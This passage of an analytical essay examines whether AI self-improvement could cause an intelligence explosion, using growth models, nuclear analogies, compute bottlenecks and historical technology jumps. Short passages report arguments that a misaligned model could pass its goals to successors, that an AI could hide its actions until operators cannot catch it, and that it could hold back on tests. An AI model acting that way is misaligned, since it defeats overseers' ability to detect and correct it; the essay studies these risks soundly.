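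In the growth equation, this lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17. Without retraining, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the infinite series takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. With retraining, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time, and the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first. This matches Davidson's conclusion that retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, and the series would take about 70 per cent longer.

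Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly automates the research before anyone has shortened the training runs. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
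| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The delay is much larger here because the first training run is still long when the explosion starts. If automation came gradually, developers would have time to shorten their training runs. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training a leading model still takes about three months when AI takes over the research, but much more plausible if training already takes a month or less. Part of the delay comes from having less computing power for research, because in the model with retraining, only half the computing goes to research.

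His argument that retraining wouldn't stop acceleration is convincing for the first several halvings of training time but weaker after that, because he assumes developers can keep halving it forever. He warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread a training run across enough chips at once. In that case, Ord's theorem rules out the infinity in the spreadsheet, though progress could already be extremely fast before training reached its minimum length.

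Developers may also be able to make an existing system more useful without retraining it, through better scaffolds, fine-tuning and cheaper ways of running it. Davidson left these improvements out of the retraining model, but notes that they could allow a very fast takeoff if the gains were large.

### Are chips and training runs like delayed neutrons?

In Fermi's pile, delayed neutrons were fewer than one in a hundred but accounted for about 99 per cent of the average generation time.

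Training runs can take up most of a round of AI research in much the same way. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the round shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, and training makes up more than three-quarters of it. But every new model has to go through training, whereas most neutrons in a pile cause the next fission without any long delay.

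Delayed neutrons are a closer match for fast and slow improvements that happen side by side. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in AI leads to a further 0.6 per cent within a week through better software, and 0.5 per cent a year later through better chips. These add up to 1.1 per cent, more than the original gain, so the gains keep growing. However, the software improvements alone die out after turning 1 per cent into 2.5 per cent, and further growth has to wait for the chips. Each year's gains are therefore only 25 per cent larger than the previous year's.

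If the software figure rose to 0.9, each year's gains would be five times as large as the previous year's. Above 1, software improvements would sustain themselves without better chips, just as prompt neutrons sustain a chain reaction without delayed neutrons in a reactor beyond prompt criticality. At 1.05, weekly gains would grow about 13-fold in a year from software alone.

The delay could therefore stop holding back AI progress if the fast loops became strong enough by themselves, or if developers shortened the slow steps. Fermi couldn't make a fragment of uranium release its neutron any sooner, but AI developers can shorten their training runs, and competition gives them a strong reason to. Chips and training runs may well slow AI progress today, but much less dependably than delayed neutrons slow the reaction in a pile.

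Governments or companies could decide to keep the delay. The possible restrictions Ord lists include limits on how much capability can rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. He also suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. This seems like a sensible first step, since a sharp fall in these times would be a warning that outsiders can't easily get from test scores.

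### Why measurements may not settle the matter

Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would grow about 310-fold in the first year, but Ord points out that it would never become infinite in a finite time. Many people would still take the pattern as a sign of such "singular" growth.

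As with returns to research, measuring the generation time over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion. Rounds that are shrinking quickly could reach their minimum length next month, and rounds that have stayed the same length could start to shrink. Measurements of intelligence are also rough, and small differences near the threshold completely change what happens later. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against one. He recommends also tracking how the returns are changing and how much further the generation time can fall.

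A measure of AI progress could even go to infinity just because of how it is defined. Engineers sometimes measure reliability by the average time a system runs before it fails. If the system stops failing, this time becomes infinite, although the success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity for one kind of computer work while the AI still lacked other abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

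### A faster pace without an explosion

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview with Ord, reports that he thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. One reason is that AI research involves more than coding. It also requires choosing the right experiments and inventing new concepts, which current systems haven't shown they can do. Even if AI learned to do all of this, progress might level off as the work became more complex.

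He still considers the feedback dangerous, even if it only sped up research by a constant factor of ten. In the two years a regulator might take to write a rule, AI would advance as much as it would have in twenty years at the old pace. AI might also speed up programming more than safety research, so that each new level of capability arrived with weaker safeguards than it otherwise would have.

Ord also worries that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could pass those goals on to the successor it helps design. If a laboratory that now takes a year to produce a new generation worked ten times faster, it would produce one every five weeks. If its staff needed six months to discover the problem, the model could by then have four or five generations of successors.

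## Bottlenecks and ceilings

A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate AI research could weaken after it started. The same thing happens in every nuclear explosion. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split. As the uranium heated, it expanded and let more neutrons escape. Within about a millionth of a second, k had fallen below 1 and the reaction was dying out.

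The bomb destroyed a city even though most of its fuel did not fission, but the energy it released depended heavily on when the core flew apart. If a reaction doubles in each generation, the last seven generations release more than 99 per cent of the energy. If the core had flown apart seven generations earlier, a difference of less than 0.1 microseconds, the bomb would have released less than 1 per cent as much energy.

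Reactor designers use a gentler form of the same effect. In most reactors, uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as the fuel gets hotter, so rising power lowers k and the reaction settles without anyone moving a control rod. Operators of some research reactors can briefly push k past prompt criticality and let the heat bring it back down within a fraction of a second. Whether heat lowers k depends on the reactor's design. At Chernobyl in 1986, boiling in the cooling water raised it.

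AI research could run into a bottleneck, a scarce input that makes further gains in AI less useful, much as heat weakens the reaction in a well-designed reactor. It could also reach a ceiling, a level beyond which efficiency can't improve.

### When AI does only part of the research

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f of research v times as fast as people would, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/v). The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f), which would require AI to do its share instantly.

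| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The feedback weakens well before research reaches the limit. When AI does 90 per cent of the work at human speed, making it 1 per cent faster speeds up research by 0.9 per cent. Once AI is nine times as fast as people, the same improvement speeds up research by only 0.5 per cent, and at a hundred times as fast, by less than 0.1 per cent. A loop could therefore start above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and drop below it solely because AI had become much faster at its share of the work.

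However, AI's share of the work would probably keep rising, and the limit on the speed-up would rise with it. Partial automation rules out singular growth unless AI's share gets arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, but it still allows a tenfold speed-up, which is enough to worry Ord.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In their example, training depends on two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up:

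1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the overall efficiency. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, each process uses one unit of computing, for a total of 2. If AI then makes the second process a hundred times as efficient, that process uses only 0.01 units and the total falls to 1.01, so A almost doubles. A 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only 0.01 per cent at the end.

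If AI later improves the first process a hundredfold too, the total resources needed fall from 1.01 to 0.02. This raises overall efficiency about fiftyfold, whereas the earlier hundredfold improvement to the other process only doubled it. So if research speeds up and then stalls, that is weak evidence that AI has run out of ways to accelerate it, because most of the benefit may depend on improving the remaining process.

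Some algorithms also have low ceilings. A kernel, the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip, can at most double in efficiency if it already reaches half of the theoretical maximum. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where answers take little compute to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. Developing a new model architecture is harder, because testing it properly can take an expensive training run.

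Training compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve, since many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

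They also give a good reason not to rely on this. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected ever larger runs and had little reason to look for anything else. If computing power stopped growing, researchers, human or AI, could look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some university laboratories do today. Data from years when computing power was growing quickly can't show how well that search would go.

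### Can researchers replace computing power?

Testing ideas in AI usually means training models, which takes a lot of chips, and automating the researchers doesn't supply more of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising laboratory will use σ per cent more computing per researcher.

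The table shows how total research effort changes as the number of researchers grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can at most double the effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when software progress would accelerate. If σ is above 1, compute isn't a bottleneck in the long run, and progress accelerates if r > 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

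At σ = 1, the need for computing reduces the returns without capping them. *GATE*'s default values of λ and β give an r of 1.25. If experiments and researchers each account for half of the effort, and only the number of researchers grows, the effective r is half that, about 0.63. So the earlier estimates of r hold without adjustment only if σ is clearly above 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They compared the relative price of labour and computing with how much of each the companies used, in two versions:

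- In the first, research needs people and raw computing power. This gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can replace computing easily.
- In the second, research needs people and experiments close to the size of the largest current models. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. People then can't replace experiments at all.

The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As computing got cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing and staff were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that extra staff could not have replaced the experiments.

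Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they applied one ratio to every company in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent one third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. Being wrong by the same factor throughout would not distort the results, but a change in the true ratio over time could distort both.

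This is a particular problem for the experiments version. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first version is fragile too. When they calculated computing prices differently, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the difference is crucial for an intelligence explosion.

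Eth and Davidson reply, in Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, that researchers might get around the limit on the compute that experiments need, which could allow a runaway loop even without more chips. Researchers could choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a laboratory that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size of its largest model can run a thousand times as many. If that factor is fixed, it raises the pace but doesn't remove the bottleneck, but if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating, the effect is the same as a growing supply of experiments. Whether AI will keep improving in this way is probably the most important thing to find out, and we can't learn it from data on human researchers.

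More efficient algorithms relieve a shortage of computing for experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from models well behind the frontier. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of today's ability. But the same computing now produces a more capable best model, and an experiment at that model's scale takes as much computing as before.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if thinking became abundant while experiments stayed scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments. They also test a pessimistic model of technology as a whole, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort still makes progress about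 13 times as fast. They concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up becomes unclear once the model also includes ideas getting harder to find.

Laboratories can also buy more chips. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, so a shortage may last only until new data centres are built. Public opposition could delay construction for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local resistance stopped in the first three months of 2026.

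They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad uses bottlenecks as part of a wider argument against a demanding version of the "singularity hypothesis", in which AI's general intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level.

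Thorstad's main reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that using AIs as researchers wouldn't avoid this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, not from who works on them.

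The growth models already include this effect as β. It prevents acceleration only if difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI researchers, and Thorstad's own semiconductor example suggests the opposite. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity, an r of about 5. AI software could have much worse returns. But research productivity can fall whether r is above or below 1, so the fall alone doesn't show whether AI progress would accelerate.

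Thorstad argues that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up but the rest can't, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. He is right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who predicts singular growth. But he goes too far when he concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, because a bottleneck in a tenth of the work would still allow progress at up to ten times the present pace.

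The physical limits Thorstad cites mostly concern hardware. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips are hard to keep cool, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower growth in computing power. They are weaker reasons to doubt a software explosion, which by definition happens on existing chips. Software must have limits too, but whether they would prevent an explosion depends on how far away they are.

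Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. How slow the growth looks depends partly on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings. More importantly, models based on algorithmic efficiency only require the same chips to run twice as many researchers of the same quality, not researchers who are twice as intelligent. Thorstad's point is stronger against claims about how powerful the resulting systems would be, since a million competent researchers might not match a single mind far more intelligent than any of them.

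Finally, he argues that the arguments in favor are weak. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only one moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't support a claim about long chains of improvement.

Bostrom's argument for faster-than-exponential growth supposes that AI systems were doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and infers that each further gain was getting easier. Thorstad points out that research effort in semiconductors in fact rose eighteenfold. If capacity means transistors, and twice as many researchers do twice as much, Bostrom's assumptions give a growth exponent p of 2. Allowing for the rise in effort lowers p to about 1.8, still well above the value of 1 that gives exponential growth. Thorstad's conclusion that the model wouldn't support even exponential growth therefore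 depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity.

Thorstad shows that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom established the hypothesis. His reasons for doubt also make growth over many orders of magnitude less likely. They are much weaker against a shorter burst, which depends on whether returns stay high enough for long enough. Published measurements of those returns are uncomfortably close to the threshold.

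### How far could efficiency improve?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how far AI algorithms are from their ceiling by comparing AI with people. By adulthood, a human brain has used very roughly 10²⁴ calculations to learn. They suppose that a future model trained with 10²⁹ calculations, the amount they expected for GPT-6, would be as capable as a person. Such a model would have needed 100,000 times as many calculations as a person, which leaves room for algorithms to become at least that much more efficient.

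They think the real ceiling is probably far higher. AI models can reuse the same connections in several places, which a brain can't, and people see perhaps 10,000 times less data in a lifetime than would be ideal for a brain's size. But progress could stop well short of the ceiling. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings. If progress were equally likely to stop at any point along the way, it would last about eight doublings on average, a gain of around 300-fold. The estimate also depends on how much training a human-level model needs, which is very uncertain.

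How long it takes to use up this room depends on the initial pace of research and on whether it then speeds up or slows down. If the first doubling takes a month, that is nearly eight times as fast as algorithms would improve if their efficiency tripled every year.

| Growth exponent p | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 years |
| 0.9 | 31 months |
| 1 | 17 months |
| 1.08 | 11 months |
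| 1.2 | 7 months |

Feedback slightly below the threshold would still use up a 100,000-fold gain in under three years, provided research started that fast.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) combined these elements into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, then simulate many possible outcomes. The results depend mainly on how much automation speeds up software progress at first, how strong the returns to software research are, and how far software is from its effective limits. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from more computing power, so better software alone would have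 to match the gains from both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute and algorithms together have been improving more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, three years of progress is a factor of a thousand, which is well within the efficiency gap between AI and the human brain. Ten years is a factor of ten billion. If the gap is 100,000-fold, software would have to close it and then become 100,000 times as efficient as a brain, all within a year. The larger forecast, of ten years' progress in one, therefore requires the limits on software efficiency to be far beyond anything found in nature.

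Those limits are also the part of the forecast with the least evidence. In a reply to comments, one of the authors explained that they had interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above the brain's, then had others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and accepted that the range should have been much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also include limits closer to today's systems, and under those limits the explosion could end after only a few doublings.

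## Whether technologies and AI abilities arrive in jumps

AI could also advance suddenly without feedback, if somebody found a method far better than earlier ones. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that arrived this way. Their sudden arrival is easy to confuse with the sudden growth of a chain reaction.

### The pile and the bomb

Katja Grace of AI Impacts distinguishes two nuclear jumps in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). The first happens within a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive when it passes its threshold. Yudkowsky compared AI to this jump. The second was in the power of explosives. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. Grace argues that Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't imply that AI will arrive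 as suddenly as nuclear weapons did, though someone who only vaguely remembers that AI is like nuclear weapons might conclude that it will.

Chain reactions alone can't explain the leap, because older explosives also used them, but with chemical energy. The timing also counts against this explanation, since nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if the new weapons had improved gradually over the next seven years, each year's progress would have equaled roughly a thousand years at the old rate.

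The energy available from nuclear reactions explains much more. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) puts the energy in a kilogram of uranium at about 80 million megajoules, against 4.6 for TNT, a ratio of more than 17 million. It lists nothing between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear source, which holds thousands of times more energy per kilogram. The first bombs released roughly a four-thousandth of the energy that an equal weight of uranium could have, but this was still 4,500 times as much as the same weight of TNT.

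In this later essay, Grace does give the threshold a secondary part in explaining the jump. A better source of energy doesn't have to produce a leap straight away. The first turbojet cars to beat cars with piston engines were only slightly faster, and turbojet cars then kept improving. Nuclear weapons might also have started out only slightly better than earlier bombs, but she argued that weak ones were impossible because a bomb needs a critical mass to explode at all. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and gave the example of the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still some 400 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT. The jump therefore seems to come mostly from the gap in energy between nuclear and chemical explosives.

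For AI to make a similar leap, researchers would need to find a source of ability far richer than their present methods, with no intermediate methods along the way. Grace sees no obvious candidate. There could be one that nobody has noticed, but the history of the bomb is not evidence that it exists. Physicists could calculate the energy of fission years before anyone built a bomb, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation.

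Whether nuclear weapons were a leap also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares costs in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Making one more early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the whole wartime project is included. These figures are rough, and they understate the cost of conventional bombs because they count only the TNT. Still, they show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Someone who tracked only that measure in 1945 would have missed that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

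### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts then looked for similar jumps in other technologies. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty and some by searching for graphs that looked abrupt. It looked for historical data on measures that each development might have affected, and dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

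The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

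AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them contained a total of 88 jumps, although most of these were in trends too messy for a jump to be surprising. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of these events.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
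|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | About 230 |
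| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

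About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, and on average such jumps made up 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. These numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound, though it says it studied some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps elsewhere in their history. After the research, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, but still not very common.

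Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look enormous in fields that were hardly moving. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power. If they had instead been improving by 10 per cent a year, the same leap to 4,500 times the power of TNT would have counted as about 80 years of progress, too few to be called "large".

The study included two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of data. But AI progress is fast, so a few years of it at once could be very disruptive and still fall below the study's ten-year threshold.

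The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve it is measured against. The researchers normally assumed linear or exponential growth. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. However, the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic trend did not continue. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody seems to have built a bigger ship for about forty years.

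### What caused the jumps

Several of the ten jumps came from technologies that improved steadily but didn't count toward the trend until they passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

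Missiles are a purer example, since they coast for most of their flight and must start out very fast to travel far. A missile needs about 7,000 knots for even the shortest Atlantic crossing, while the fastest crossing by plane in AI Impacts' data, from 1945, was at 288 knots. A missile therefore could not cross the ocean only slightly faster than a plane. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds climb could have predicted the jump by working out the speed a rocket needed to cross.

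Other jumps came in measures that few people were trying to improve. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It was inaccurate, its payload was small, and its barrel wore out quickly, but it happened to fire shells far higher than any earlier gun. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for all other measures. Progress was usually smoother on measures closer to a technology's purpose.

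Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in AI would give reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause while everyone else caught up.

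### Christiano's slightly worse version

Gradualists can explain why jumps are less common in measures people care about. In outline, the argument of Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, is:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the technology itself.
2. If many people want it, somebody will therefore make the slightly worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would be almost as useful, so people would use it heavily.
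4. So the world will already have changed radically by the time incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will arrive before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research by then. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he wasn't certain of this and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

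The study of past technologies fits the first two steps quite well. Planes flew for sixteen years before one crossed the Atlantic nonstop, and airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain just one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The third step is more doubtful, because the early planes were only slightly worse than the one that crossed the Atlantic, yet they were useless for making that crossing.

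### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky replies mainly to this third step. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that a precursor can have 95 per cent of the technology and less than 10 per cent of the effect. He says the Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous plane, but none that "flew but 80% slower". He also asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

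His AI examples are more relevant. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI methods, by his account, but it broke the trend in playing strength. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was a true precursor of AlphaFold 2, but only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would expect, but people didn't use it heavily.

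Christiano could answer the Go example by pointing out that his argument assumes many people are trying. Few companies had a commercial reason to spend heavily on a Go program, so a well-funded newcomer could leap ahead. A system that could automate much of the economy would attract far more money and competitors. AlphaGo is therefore a weak guide to progress at the frontier today, though it could still be a fair guide to neglected abilities that turn out to matter.

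Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its abilities improve smoothly, because its situation can have thresholds. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have a good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would probably catch it. Once it could hide everything, it could act without being caught. An AI might also hold back on tests, so that measured progress looked slow until it no longer needed to pretend. The step from our ape ancestors to humans is his favourite example of a small change in design with a huge effect.

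Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, and nobody knows which measure to plot until afterwards.

This reply is weak because it can fit almost any history. Its defenders can say that the threshold is still ahead if progress looks smooth, or that it has been crossed if progress jumps. Christiano's view has a similar problem, since someone looking back can usually find a measure that improved smoothly. Neither view is very informative about AI until it is tied to particular measures chosen in advance.

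It also seems possible to work out when a slightly worse AI would be useful. Suppose trying the AI takes almost no effort, but a person has to check its answer, which takes a fraction c of the work of doing the job by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability s and a person redoes the failures, the job takes on average c + (1 − s) of the work it used to, which is a saving whenever s is greater than c. People will therefore start using the AI once it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time if checking takes a tenth of the work, but will wait until it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time if checking takes nine-tenths. Christiano's third step should therefore hold for work like programming, where tests catch many mistakes quickly, but fail where mistakes are hard to spot or impossible to undo.

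### A smooth index and a sudden score

AI progress since 2024 supports both of them. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is less than a month ahead of a steady 15 points a year. Epoch found that the index rose only about half as fast before April 2024, so the pace changed, but without any visible jump.

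(On the AI Impacts scale, a jump of ten years would mean 150 points at once. The whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41.)

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments that people can all solve, look very different. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September on the foundation's standard test setup, the fairest one for comparing models. Judged by this test alone, AI went from very poor to fairly good in six months.

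Both records can be accurate. Suppose an AI's chance of success depends on some underlying ability x through the formula

success = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This gives an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table shows what happens when x rises in equal steps.

| x | Success rate | Gain since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7 per cent | |
| −4 | 1.8 per cent | 1.1 points |
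| −3 | 4.7 per cent | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 12 per cent | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 27 per cent | 15 points |
| 0 | 50 per cent | 23 points |
| 1 | 73 per cent | 23 points |

The underlying ability never speeds up, but the last two steps add more to the success rate than the first four together. Running the formula backwards on the real scores gives an x of about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, so x rose by about 1.1 a month over the first four months and 1.0 a month over the next six weeks. Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but they are consistent with smooth progress in the underlying ability.

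The match with Epoch's index is less close. The index usually gains only about seven points in six months. For that gain to move x by 5.8, each point would have to more than double the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3. Perhaps success on this kind of task is that sensitive to general ability. Or developers may have worked specifically on such tasks once the test came out. In that case, this ability did grow unusually fast, but the index obscured the growth by averaging it with other abilities.

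The choice of test also affects how sudden progress looks. People who design benchmarks usually look for tasks that humans can do and today's AI can't. Scores on such a benchmark start on the flat part of the curve, just before it gets steep, so a sudden rise soon afterwards is not very surprising. AI Impacts had a similar selection problem, because it looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped.

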